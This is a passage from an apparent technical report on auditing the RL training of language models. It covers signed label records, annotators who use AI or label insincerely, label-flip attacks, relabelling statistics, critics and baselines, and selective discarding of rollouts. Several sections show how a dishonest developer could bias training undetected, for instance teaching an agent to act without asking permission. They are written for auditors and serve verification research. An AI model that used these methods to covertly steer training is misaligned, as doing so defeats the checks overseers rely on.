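| Prompt | Attach a judgement about one question to another |
| Both responses, in the order shown | Swap the responses, which reverses the label |
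| Choice and its strength | Turn "slightly better" into "much better", or a tie into a win |
| Instructions shown | Pass off a judgement of helpfulness as a judgement of safety |
| Time | Add labels after seeing how the trained model behaves |
| Pseudonymous annotator identity | Pass off a thousand labels from one person as the views of a thousand people |
| Signature | Invent the whole record |

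Labelling instructions define what "better" means. OpenAI told the InstructGPT labellers to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Given the same two responses, a labeller could therefore correctly choose a different one under each set of instructions.

A digital signature is a short value that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. The annotator's device would hash the finished record and sign the hash. Nobody could then alter the record without invalidating the signature. This works only if the annotator alone holds the private key, since a developer with a copy could sign anything. Outside companies supply many annotators, and they could check each person's identity and vouch for their public key. The auditor would then have to trust these companies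 not to collude with the developer.

Someone outside the developer also needs to confirm the time, because a developer can set its own clock. The developer could collect each day's records in a Merkle tree and publish the root or send it to a third party. Akgül and colleagues use Merkle commitments to tie a dataset's sources, licences and preprocessing to a single manifest, and label records could go into the same structure.

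Preprocessing belongs there because developers rarely train on every label they collect. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 40,000 pairs, each rated by three to five annotators on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers kept the three ratings closest to one another and averaged them. If five annotators answered −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2, the average of all five would be 0, a tie. The three closest ratings are 1, 2 and 2, which average 1.67 and round to 2, in favor of the second response. The researchers also dropped pairs on which even the closest three ratings differed by more than 2. The high agreement they report, a weighted kappa of 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, is for the labels left after this filtering.

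Filtering of this kind is a reasonable way to remove careless answers, but it also lets a dishonest developer choose the outcome. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict flipped on 18.6% of the prompts. The consistent annotators had rated the content an average of 13 points out of 100 more harmful. A developer who wanted a more permissive model could find a pretext for removing them instead.

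The developer should therefore commit to the unfiltered labels and the filtering rule before training the reward model. It should also commit to the list of pairs before sending them out for labelling. Otherwise it could have the same pairs labelled several times and keep the batch it liked best, and every label in that batch would carry a valid signature.

### Whether a person made the label, and sincerely

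A record with all these parts is strong evidence that the label has not changed since a certain date, because that depends only on the hash function and on whoever recorded the date. It is weaker evidence that a person made the label, because a signature shows only that a key was used, and a program can use a key too. It contains almost no evidence that the person judged sincerely.

Some annotators use language models to do their work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several OpenAI contractors had been fired for this. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which summarises Cox's report, one contractor described the practice as constant, and internal guidelines told reviewers not to use AI-detection software because it is unreliable. Mercor, which supplied some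 of the contractors, replied that it bans the practice and removes anyone it catches. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* relays *New Scientist* interviews in which a worker who had been promoted to catch offenders describes software that took screenshots at random moments. Some screenshots showed a chatbot open in another tab.

These accounts come from a handful of anonymous workers, so they do not establish how common the practice is. Surveys give a rough idea for written answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers written by a language model. The paper also cites earlier estimates that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers use language models to produce text.

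Those percentages can't be assumed to hold for preference labels. Choosing between two responses takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so annotators may be less tempted to use a language model. But its use is also harder to detect. Researchers in the survey mostly recognised machine-written answers by their style or by how fast they arrived, and a choice between two buttons has no style. Wang and colleagues banned language-model tools and asked annotators to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words, which gives reviewers some text to check, though an annotator could have a language model write the justification as well.

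Insincere labels can also come from people working unaided. One contractor in the International Business Times article, who had trained models for several companies, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer. The signature on such a label would still be valid. Developers can catch some of this by mixing in pairs with an obvious answer. Repeating pairs would reveal an annotator who chooses at random, but one who always picks the worse answer would be consistent, so developers need the obvious pairs too.

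Even a careful and honest annotator may have no settled preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 cases in which one person had given the same response very different ratings. They judged that in 25 of them the content, such as a routine greeting, gave the person no basis for a preference. In another 14, the person seemed to have formed a view on the spot, depending on which aspect came to mind. The researchers classified the cases by their own reading, and the cases were few and all selected because they were inconsistent. Still, the classification implies that an auditor could confirm every fact about a label's origin and learn little about what people value.

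### How much altered labels matter

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that the performance of ordinary DPO drops quickly as the share of flipped labels grows. Better training rules can recover much of the loss. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests a rule that gives suspicious labels less weight, using 19,852 comparisons and a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels flipped at random, the resulting policies won 53% to 55% of comparisons against a policy that ordinary DPO had trained on clean labels.

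An attacker who chooses which labels to alter can affect training more than random mistakes would, even with fewer altered labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) distinguishes random mistakes from deliberate changes, which can steer training toward outputs the attacker wants.

Chatbot Arena is a public website where users compare answers from two AI models. It ranks the models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the users' votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the votes that most affected the ranking. They found that removing 0.003% of all votes, or one or two in a set of 50,000, could change which model ranked first. They confirmed each such result by refitting the scores without those votes.

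This doesn't mean that two labels could corrupt a reward model. First place in a ranking can depend on a tiny gap between two models, while a reward model learns from thousands of pairs and no single label dominates. Rankings from MT-bench, which used expert annotators and carefully written prompts, were much more robust in the same tests. But the share of altered labels is a poor guide to the harm for reward models too, because the harm also depends on which labels are altered.

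### Relabelling a sample

An auditor who doubts a set of labels can show a random sample of the committed pairs to new people and count how often they choose the recorded response. Suppose honest labels match the new ones at a rate *a*, and somebody has flipped a fraction *f* of the recorded labels. A flipped label matches whenever the honest one would not have, so the agreement becomes

b = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f = a − f(2a − 1).

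If the honest agreement is 75%, flipping a fraction f of the labels lowers it to b = 75% − f/2. Flipping 10% of the labels gives 70% agreement, and flipping 1% gives 74.5%.

To tell such a drop from chance, the auditor needs about

n = [1.645 √(a(1 − a)) + 0.842 √(b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²

pairs. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to a one-sided test that wrongly accuses an honest developer 5% of the time and catches a dishonest one 80% of the time. For *f* of 10%, this is (0.712 + 0.386)² / 0.05², or about 480 pairs. For *f* of 1%, it is about 46,600.

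| Honest agreement | Pairs to detect 10% flipped | Pairs to detect 1% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 1,060 | 104,000 |
| 75% | 480 | 46,600 |
| 90% | 100 | 8,900 |
| 95% | 50 | 3,800 |

An auditor can afford to relabel a few hundred pairs. The 1% standard requires more pairs than the whole HelpSteer3 dataset contains, so relabelling every pair in it once would not be enough.

The calculation assumes that annotators choose one of two responses, with no ties, that the flips are spread at random over easy and hard pairs, and that the pairs are independent. The 36 pairs from one ranking are not independent, so the auditor should sample whole rankings. The new labellers should be of the same kind as the original ones and see the same instructions.

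The auditor also has to know the honest rate, which is the hardest requirement to meet. With 480 pairs, a developer fails the test when agreement falls below about 71.8%. If the honest rate for these pairs were 72% instead of 75%, an honest developer would fail about 45% of the time. Measured rates differ by more than three points between projects, so the auditor can't use a published figure.

An auditor can estimate how often honest labellers would agree on the audited pairs by showing each sampled pair to two new people and measuring how often they agree with each other. If their errors are independent, the auditor needs roughly 500 pairs and 1,000 new labels to detect that 10% of the original labels were flipped. This is about twice the labelling work of collecting one new label per pair.

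Sampling by topic helps catch a developer who concentrates the changes on a few subjects. Suppose a developer reversed every label on one subject, such as criticism of a particular government, and no others. These might be 1% of all labels, and a general sample would miss them. But agreement on that subject would fall from 75% to 25%, so relabeling six pairs would be enough to test it. If the auditor flags the subject when at most two of the six match, the test will catch reversed labels 83% of the time and wrongly flag unaltered ones 4% of the time. An auditor who tests a hundred subjects this way should expect about four false alarms and would have to relabel more pairs for each.

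A drop in agreement does not show what caused it. An annotator who chooses at random matches new labellers half the time, so making 20% of the labels random lowers agreement as much as deliberately flipping 10%. Some misconduct may cause no drop at all. In *TaP*, language models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, so on similar tasks, an auditor who relabelled a dataset labelled entirely by a chatbot might find nothing wrong.

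### Labels from language models

Many developers openly use a language model as the annotator. UltraFeedback, a public dataset that several of these studies use, took its labels from GPT-4. If the developer makes the same commitments as for any grader model, an auditor can recompute the labels, and the relabelling audit becomes ordinary rescoring. If a rerun reproduces only 95% of the honest labels because of small numerical differences, the auditor needs about 3,800 pairs to detect 1% flipped, instead of 46,600. Auditors can't recompute GPT-4's labels this way because the model is available only as a service, so those labels remain attested.

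The commitment has to include details that would hardly affect a person's verdict. When Jha used three open models as judges, swapping the order of the two responses reversed the verdict on 24% to 45% of the pairs. Changing the output format from a structured JSON object to a single digit had a larger effect. With the same instructions, temperature and seed, one judge's verdicts matched its earlier ones on only 47.2% of 500 pairs.

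A label that anyone can recompute may still be a bad guide to what people want. In *TaP*, the language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the rate among people, but this is better evidence that the models are similar than that they are accurate. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested a language model against people's own clear preferences about answers that drew on their personal information. The model predicted their choices 59.6% of the time and favoured the personalised answers much more often than the people did. A small model fitted to the participants' judgements reached 72.8%. An auditor should therefore record which labels are AI-generated, because these are better evidence of how the developer trained the model than of human approval.

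### Ratings from users

Developers also collect ratings from their products' users, for instance when a user picks the better of two answers. Nobody trains these raters, gives them common instructions or checks that they are paying attention, and some may be automated accounts. Huang, Shen and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred injected votes were enough to change the top of Chatbot Arena's ranking.

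The relabelling audit often can't be used on human preference labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants judged answers to their own questions, based on facts about their own lives. A stranger doesn't know whether a reminder of last month's illness was welcome, so only the original user could judge the pair again, and the auditor may have no way to reach them.

User ratings also lack an independent party to vouch for who signed them, as a labelling company can for contracted annotators. A developer that runs the app controls the accounts, the clock and the software that would sign each rating. It could give each user a receipt containing the hash of their rating and its place in the day's Merkle tree. Users who kept their receipts could check that their ratings went into the committed data unaltered, and a few hundred volunteers doing this would make large-scale tampering risky.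 Receipts can't expose ratings from invented users, because there is no real user to report them. The developer should label user ratings separately in the transcript, so that the auditor can see how much of the training depended on them.

### Annotators' privacy

An auditor wants to know that different people made the labels, but the annotators may not want anyone to know which labels are theirs. The InstructGPT labellers sometimes judged outputs on controversial and sensitive topics. A few hundred judgements under one pseudonym could reveal a person's politics, and the timestamps would show when they work. Anyone with the payroll records could link the pseudonym to a name.

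Removing annotators' pseudonyms from the labels would make audits much worse. Two of the four datasets that Jha tried to analyse could not support a comparison between groups of annotators, and Jha recommends keeping each annotator's labels separate. A pseudonym that lasts one project is a fair compromise. It lets the auditor check whether one person produced an implausible number of labels or contradicted themselves, without building a profile of that person over years. The labelling company can keep the list of names and confirm to the auditor that each pseudonym belongs to a different person.

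The developer need not record annotators' demographic, ideological and psychological traits to screen for unreliable work, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that these traits explained almost none of the differences in how consistent annotators were. Qualifications are more useful to record, because experts and crowdworkers judge differently. The developer can commit to the whole set of records, with a random number in each hash to prevent guessing, and open only the ones the auditor samples.

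The prompts may expose other people's private information. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that people working to improve OpenAI's models read real ChatGPT conversations, some of which contain sensitive personal information. Relabelling a sample of these conversations would show them to more strangers. The auditor could have the relabelling done inside the trusted cluster, or exclude the most personal conversations and accept that it cannot check those labels.

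Annotators or users may also ask the developer to delete their data. The developer can erase the record and its random number but leave the hash in the Merkle tree, so every other record can still be verified. But the developer can no longer replay any training step that used the deleted label. The transcript should mark these gaps and give the date of each request, because a dishonest developer might otherwise claim that labels the auditor had asked to see had been deleted.

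## Critics and other baselines

An auditor can't verify a training run by checking the scores alone, because the trainer subtracts a baseline from each score before updating the policy. Even if every score is correct, a developer can change the training by changing the baselines.

### How a critic turns one score into many advantages

A critic predicts a rollout's final score from the text written so far. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) describes the usual design as a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs one number. The critic makes a prediction at every token, so the trainer can give some tokens more credit than others, whereas a group average gives every token in a rollout the same credit.

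Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, set out the standard way to turn these predictions into advantages, which they tested on simulated robots learning to walk. The trainer first computes an error for each token:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The state sₜ is the prompt plus all the tokens before token *t*, and V(sₜ) is the critic's prediction from that state. The reward rₜ is usually zero until the last token, and V is zero once the rollout has ended. The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1, δₜ is the amount by which token *t* raised or lowered the predicted score. The advantage adds up the errors from token *t* onwards:

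Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much the later errors count. Suppose a rollout has three tokens and a final reward of 1, γ is 1, and the critic predicts 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. The errors are 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If λ is 1, the first token's advantage is the sum of all three errors, 0.5, which equals the final reward minus the first prediction. If λ is 0, the advantage is the first error, 0.1.

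| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's prediction | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Advantage with λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Advantage with λ = 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Prediction from a critic that always outputs 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage with λ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage with λ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The same rollout with the same score can thus produce four different updates.

### The baseline theorem

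A well-known theorem seems to make these differences unimportant. If the baseline b(s) depends only on the state, subtracting it leaves the expected update unchanged. To see why, take the baseline's contribution to the gradient and average it over every token *a* that the policy could pick:

Σₐ π(a|s) b(s) ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The first step uses π∇log π = ∇π and moves b(s) outside the sum because b(s) is the same for every token. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

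For example, suppose the policy picks between two tokens with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and training can adjust one parameter that makes the first token more likely when raised. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.3 for the first token and −0.7 for the second. Their average, weighted by the token probabilities, is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, so it stays zero when both gradients are multiplied by the same baseline. Schulman and colleagues prove the result for any baseline that depends only on the states and actions before the current action.

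Swapping one critic for another would not change the answer to the auditor's question if the critic affected the policy only through the baseline, the baseline didn't change the expected update, and the expected update determined what the policy learns. The three-part test would then not require the developer to commit to the critic.

The argument is partly right. With λ of 1, a badly trained critic makes the updates noisier without biasing them. But each part of the argument fails in setups that developers use. Even the claim that the critic acts only through the baseline holds only if the critic is a separate network. If the policy and the critic share most of their weights, a design that Schulman and colleagues suggest for future work, training the critic changes the policy directly.

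### From the expected update to the actual one

An auditor replays an actual update, computed from a limited number of rollouts, and the baseline affects every such update. In the three-token example with λ of 1, one critic produces advantages of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and the other produces 1, 1 and 1. An auditor who replayed the step with the wrong critic would get the wrong weights and could not tell whether the mismatch came from that mistake or from fraud.

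These differences may not average out over a run. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied tasks in which an agent repeatedly picks one of a few actions. In one task, the better of two actions has a reward of 1, the worse has a reward of 0, and the baseline is −1. Subtracting the baseline turns the worse action's reward into +1, so each time the agent picks that action, the update makes it more likely. In 100 runs at each of three step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs settled on the worse action.

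They also compared two baselines that produce equally noisy updates, in a task with three actions, which give rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs they plotted reached the best action. With the lower one, some runs settled on the second-best action. A low baseline reinforces whatever the agent does, so a developer could perhaps use one to entrench the starting model's existing habits.

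The evidence comes from very small problems and mostly from the natural policy gradient, a method that makes large updates after rare actions. Updates for language models average over many rollouts, which probably weakens the baseline's effect. It would still be unsafe for an auditor to assume that the baseline doesn't affect a run's final policy.

A baseline can change even the expected update if the trainer limits the ratio between the current policy's probabilities and the behaviour policy's, as many trainers do. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show that adding a constant to every reward then changes the expected update. Suppose the behaviour policy picked two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the current policy gives each 0.5. The ratios are 0.83 and 1.25, and a cap of 1.2 lowers the second. The gradients of the two log-probabilities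 are 0.5 and −0.5, so a baseline b contributes b × (0.6 × 0.83 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1.2 × 0.5) on average, or about 0.01b. Without the cap it would contribute zero. The effect is small here but grows with the distance between the two policies.

### A critic with λ below 1 acts as a reward

The theorem requires a baseline that doesn't depend on the token the policy picks. With λ of 1, the trainer subtracts only V(sₜ), which the critic computes from earlier text. With a smaller λ, the advantage also includes predictions that the critic makes after the policy has picked the token. When γ is 1 and the only reward R comes at the last token, T, the formula becomes

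Aₜ = λᵀ⁻ᵗR + (1 − λ)[V(sₜ₊₁) + λV(sₜ₊₂) + … + λᵀ⁻ᵗ⁻¹V(s_T)] − V(sₜ)

In the advantage for token t, the reward has a weight of λᵀ⁻ᵗ, and the critic's later predictions share the rest. If λ is 0.95, the reward's weight is 0.6% for a token 100 places before the end, so that token's advantage comes almost entirely from the critic.

Suppose the agent in the invoice example must decide whether to ask the customer for permission. The critic predicts a score of 0.7 before the decision, 0.5 if the agent asks and 0.9 if it acts at once. With λ of 0, asking gets an advantage of −0.2 and acting at once gets +0.2, whatever score the rollout later receives. If the critic is accurate, these advantages are fair, because acting at once does lead to higher scores. If the developer has trained the critic to overrate acting at once, the policy learns to act at once even though every recorded score is correct.

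Schulman and colleagues explain the critic's role as potential shaping, an addition to the reward that cancels over a whole episode. The critic's terms cancel when λ is 1, but a lower λ discounts later terms more steeply, so they no longer cancel. Schulman and colleagues show that the resulting bias disappears if the critic is perfectly accurate. A γ below 1 biases the update however accurate the critic is.

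Developers have a good reason to accept the bias from a lower λ, since it makes the updates less noisy. In Schulman and colleagues' experiments, the best values were usually between 0.9 and 0.99. Venkatraman and colleagues compared λ values of 1 and 0.999888 on reasoning tasks with up to 8,192 tokens, and the lower value clearly improved the results in runs with two random seeds. At 8,192 tokens, a λ of 0.999888 gives the final reward a weight of about 40% at the first token. A settings file that rounded λ to three decimal places would show 1.000, so the developer has to commit to the exact value.

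### Baselines that depend on the policy's choice

If the baseline depends on the token as well as the state, b can't move outside the sum in the proof. The baseline's average contribution becomes ∇ Σₐ π(a|s) b(s,a), which is the gradient of its expected value under the policy. The trainer subtracts this, so the policy learns to maximise the reward minus the baseline.

Suppose the agent corrects the invoice in two completions but asks permission first in only one, and the committed rule scores both 1. The developer logs a baseline of 0.9 for the completion that asked and 0.1 for the other. The advantages are then 0.1 and 0.9, so the baselines alone make the update strongly favour acting without permission. An auditor who rescored both completions and replayed the gradient step would find nothing wrong.

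Researchers have used such baselines for legitimate reasons. *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines* (2018) proposes baselines that depend on the action. To keep the expected gradient unchanged, the update adds back the gradient of the expected baseline. In one of the paper's tasks, giving the baseline the location of a hole that the policy has to find speeds up learning.

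Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed the code behind several methods that use action-dependent baselines. One of them, Q-Prop, divided the advantages by their standard deviation after subtracting the baseline, but did not divide the correction. If the standard deviation is 2, the subtraction removes half the baseline and the correction adds back all of it, so the policy trains partly to maximise the baseline itself. Tucker and colleagues fixed the code and ran both versions on two simulated robots, with ten random seeds each. The original version outperformed a standard method but the corrected version did not, so the gains came from the unintended bias.

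The Q-Prop paper claimed that its method was unbiased. Tucker and colleagues found a discrepancy between this claim and the code, and say they could not have found it without the published code. An auditor likewise needs the code that computes and applies the baseline, as well as a description of it.

A baseline can also depend on the policy's choices if it is fitted to a batch of rollouts and then used on the same batch, as in another method that Tucker and colleagues examined. Schulman and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a critic that fits its batch perfectly makes every error δ zero, and the policy learns nothing. Their algorithm updates the policy before the critic. An indexing mistake would do similar harm. A critic outputs a prediction after reading each token, and the baseline for token 5 must be the prediction made after token 4. If the code used the prediction made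 after token 5, the run would penalise tokens that raised the predicted score.

A critic can safely use information that the policy doesn't have if that information would be the same whichever token the policy picked. Venkatraman and colleagues trained critics on inputs of this kind, such as the correct answer or the other rollouts in the group along with their scores. The rollout's own score, its later tokens and any later feedback on it are not safe to use. In all four of their experiments, on a model with 4 billion weights, the critics with extra inputs did better than ordinary ones, and the gain was largest when the critic had the solved grid of a Sudoku puzzle. If developers adopt this method, the transcript will need to include all of the critic's inputs.

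### Replaying a critic

A critic is effectively a second training run inside the first. It has its own weights, optimiser state and learning rate, and its own loss, usually the squared difference between its predictions and the scores that the rollouts eventually received:

L = Σₜ (V(sₜ) − R)²

Venkatraman and colleagues start the critic from a copy of the policy with a random last layer and train it for 20 steps before the policy starts learning. They suggest that developers could train a critic for much longer beforehand and reuse it across runs. Such a critic would have a training history from outside the run, as a downloaded reward model does.

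To replay one update, the auditor would:

1. load the weights and optimiser states of both networks from the last checkpoint,
2. run the critic on the recorded rollouts and their committed extra inputs,
3. compute the advantages from these predictions, the confirmed scores, γ and λ,
4. repeat the policy's update,
5. repeat the critic's update, using the same scores as targets,
6. compare both sets of new weights with the record.

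If the trainer updates the critic before it computes the advantages, the auditor must follow the same order to reproduce the weights, and should note that this order biases the run. Some systems train the critic on separate hardware while the policy continues to learn, so the transcript should record which version of the critic produced each prediction.

A critic the size of the policy doubles checkpoint storage. It also needs its own tolerance, because the weights of a policy and a critic change at different rates, so the same absolute error could be negligible for one and suspicious for the other. Choi and colleagues divide the gap between the replayed and recorded weights by the distance the weights moved during the segment.

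Choi and colleagues excluded schemes that train several models together, but an auditor can still replay an update to a policy and its critic. Both networks start the update from saved weights, so the auditor can repeat their steps one after the other. Over the whole run, however, the networks depend on each other, so the developer could not have fixed a training dataset for either one in advance.

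How much the auditor has to check depends on λ. If λ is 1 and the critic is a separate network, the developer can commit to the critic's weights before sampling the rollouts it will evaluate. The theorem then applies to any critic, even one the developer trained dishonestly, apart from the effects of noise and capped ratios. The auditor can recompute a sample of the baselines and does not need to check how the critic was trained. If λ is below 1, the critic's value estimates act as rewards for the policy, so the auditor also has to check that the critic learned only from the committed scores.

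### The group average as a baseline

GRPO has no critic and instead uses the average score of all the rollouts for a prompt as its baseline. The auditor therefore recomputes an average and doesn't have to replay a second network. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that with large groups, the resulting gradient is at least as accurate as one from any baseline that depends only on the prompt.

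The group average technically breaks the theorem's condition, because it includes the score of the rollout it is subtracted from. This is harmless, because it only shrinks every advantage in the group by the same factor. In the earlier group of eight rollouts with two successes, a success had an advantage of 0.75. If the trainer leaves each rollout out of its own baseline, a success is compared with one success in the other seven, and its advantage is 1 − 1/7 = 0.857. The first figure is 7/8 of the second, and the ratio is the same for failures. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), which trains models to write programs for graphics processors, derives the general factor, 1 − 1/N for a group of N. Han and Hu note that developers can absorb it into the learning rate.

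Dividing by the group's standard deviation has a bigger effect. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this division as the step that changes what the training optimises. In a group with four successes out of eight, it raises each success's advantage from 0.5 to 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. With one success out of eight, it raises that success's advantage from 0.875 to 0.875 / 0.331 = 2.65. The division therefore gives more weight to prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. *SocialRL* (2026) finds a further error of order 1/G for a group of G rollouts.

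The developer also has to commit to a rule for forming groups. *Dr. Kernel* trains agents that work over several turns, and compares each turn with the same turn in the other rollouts. *SocialRL* takes one average over all turns of all rollouts in a group. For *ViRA* (2026), which trains agents that work with images, the rule has to settle whether rollouts on different versions of the same input belong in one group. Suppose three of four rollouts succeed on a sharp image and one of four succeeds on a blurred copy. In separate groups, a success on the sharp image has an advantage of 0.25 and a success on the blurred one has 0.75. In one group of eight, both have 0.5.

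Some methods mix the two kinds of baseline. Venkatraman and colleagues' TETHER takes a weighted average of the critic's prediction and the average score of the other rollouts. The critic's weight starts at zero, so the critic has no influence until it has shown some accuracy. After each batch, the trainer computes the weight that would have best predicted the scores, blends it into a running average and uses the result for the next batch. The developer would have to save this running average with each checkpoint, and the auditor would have to confirm that no batch used a weight fitted to its own scores.

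### Discarded rollouts

An auditor needs every score in a group to recompute the group's average. If the developer sampled more rollouts than it trained on, the auditor also needs the discarded rollouts, because the choice of which to discard can work as a reward.

Suppose the policy writes sixteen completions to the invoice prompt. Eight correct the invoice and eight get it wrong, and half of each group asked first. Under the rule that rewards correct invoices, the correct completions have an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5, so the advantages sum to zero both among the completions that asked and among those that didn't. Now the developer discards the four correct completions that asked and the four wrong ones that didn't. The remaining completions that asked all have an advantage of −0.5, and those that didn't all have +0.5. The scores are all accurate and still average 0.5, but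 the update now teaches the policy not to ask.

An ordinary run can involve a lot of selection. In *grail-v0*, where outside miners generate rollouts for a central trainer, Templar Research explains that the trainer excludes miners without a good record and discards every group in which all the rollouts got the same reward. It then ranks the remaining groups by reward per token and spread of advantages.

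Discarding groups with identical rewards affects training, even though every advantage in them is zero. *grail-v0*'s loss averages over all the tokens in a batch, so keeping one such group among four of equal length would shrink the gradient from the other three by a quarter. The filter also changes which prompts the policy learns from. With groups of eight, it discards 43% of groups for a prompt that the policy solves 90% of the time, but under 1% for a prompt that it solves half the time. *What Broke & Why* recommends a related technique, dynamic sampling, when too many groups have identical scores and the developer can't make the task easier.

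The ranking has a stronger effect because it favours prompts with short answers. Suppose two groups each have four successes out of eight, with a reward of 1 per success, but answers are 200 tokens long in the first and 2,000 in the second. The first group has ten times as much reward per token, although the spread of advantages is the same. If the committed prompts are half mathematics and half programming, and the programming answers are much longer, the trainer might learn mostly from mathematics, since it can use only a quarter to a third of the rollouts. An auditor who relied on the prompt list would then overestimate the share of training on code.

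*grail-v0* keeps or drops whole groups, so it cannot reverse the comparison within a group as the invoice developer did. Its selection is also easy to audit in principle, because the code is public and the miners upload their rollouts to shared storage. An auditor with all the rollouts and the list of miners trusted at the time could apply the filter and the ranking, then compare the result with the batch that the trainer used. Templar Research does not include this step in its list of validator checks.

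Some runs also use rollouts that only help choose the prompts. In Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026), in *DÉJÀQ*, the policy rewrites mathematics problems during the run, and the system keeps the ones that the policy solves some of the time. It estimates the success rate p̂ from K attempts and scores each problem as

K/(K − 1) × p̂(1 − p̂)

With eight attempts, a problem solved four times scores 0.29, one solved twice scores 0.21 and one solved every time scores 0. The estimates partly determine which problems the policy trains on, so the transcript should include these attempts even if no update uses them. The developer also can't commit to the problems before the run begins, or to the answers of problems that the policy has changed, so it has to commit to each one when the policy writes it.

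All of this assumes that the record contains every rollout. A developer could sample twenty completions and log only the eight it likes. A miner could do the same, and its completions would probably pass a check on their token probabilities, since the right model generated them. The record can also be incomplete for innocent reasons. Venkatraman and colleagues note that group methods have to wait for the slowest response in each group, so a developer may cut off slow responses, which tend to be long.

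To prevent this, the developer can derive each rollout's random numbers from the run's committed seed and the rollout's update, prompt and position in the group. The third rollout for a given prompt then has essentially one correct text, so the developer can't replace it with a better draw. The auditor can look for gaps in the numbering and check whether the recorded tokens match the random numbers, allowing for occasional mismatches caused by rounding. The group size must be part of the committed settings, or the developer could sample extra rollouts and choose afterwards how many to include.

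## Reference policies and KL penalties

An update can use probabilities from three models: the policy being trained, the behaviour policy that generated the rollouts, and the reference policy in the KL penalty. The last two are easy to confuse because the update uses log-probabilities of the same tokens from both.

### Behaviour policy and reference policy

Suppose the current policy gives a token a probability of 0.5, the behaviour policy gave it 0.4 and the reference policy gives it 0.2. The trainer uses the behaviour policy's probability in the ratio ρ = 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25, which multiplies the token's advantage. It uses the reference policy's probability in the penalty, which is β ln(0.5 / 0.2) ≈ 0.09 when β is 0.1. If the trainer swapped the two probabilities, the ratio would be 2.5 and the penalty 0.02. All three models are usually the same at the first update, so an auditor who replayed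 only that step would not notice the swap.

The developer has little choice about the behaviour policy, which is always an earlier state of the same run. In *grail-v0*, Templar Research trains on rollouts from a checkpoint about one six-minute cycle old. The auditor can find that checkpoint in the transcript but needs separate evidence that it generated the rollouts. The reference policy can be any model whose probabilities the developer can compute, including one that appears nowhere else in the run.

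### The penalised objective and its optimum

With a KL penalty, training tries to maximise

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(y) is the reward for a rollout y and E is the average over rollouts that the policy writes. Röpke and colleagues use this objective with a reward of 0 or 1 for mathematics problems. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why developers add the penalty. Without it, the best possible policy would give all its probability to the single text with the highest reward, and the model would lose its fluency and variety.

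The penalty can be folded into the reward by writing out the KL divergence as an average:

J(π) = E[r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))]

If a rollout's reward is 1, the KL coefficient β is 0.1, and the policy is 20 times as likely as the reference policy to generate the rollout, the reward after the KL penalty is 1 − 0.1 × ln 20 ≈ 0.7.

To find the optimum, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log π*(y) − β log π₀(y) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

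J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models are the same. So the optimum is π*, the reference policy with each text's probability multiplied by exp(r/β). Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Real runs stop before they reach the optimum, and a network may not be able to represent it exactly, but the optimum still shows which way the objective pushes the policy.

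### How a change of reference acts as a reward

Now suppose the developer replaces the reference policy π₀ with another model, π₁. The quantity inside the average becomes
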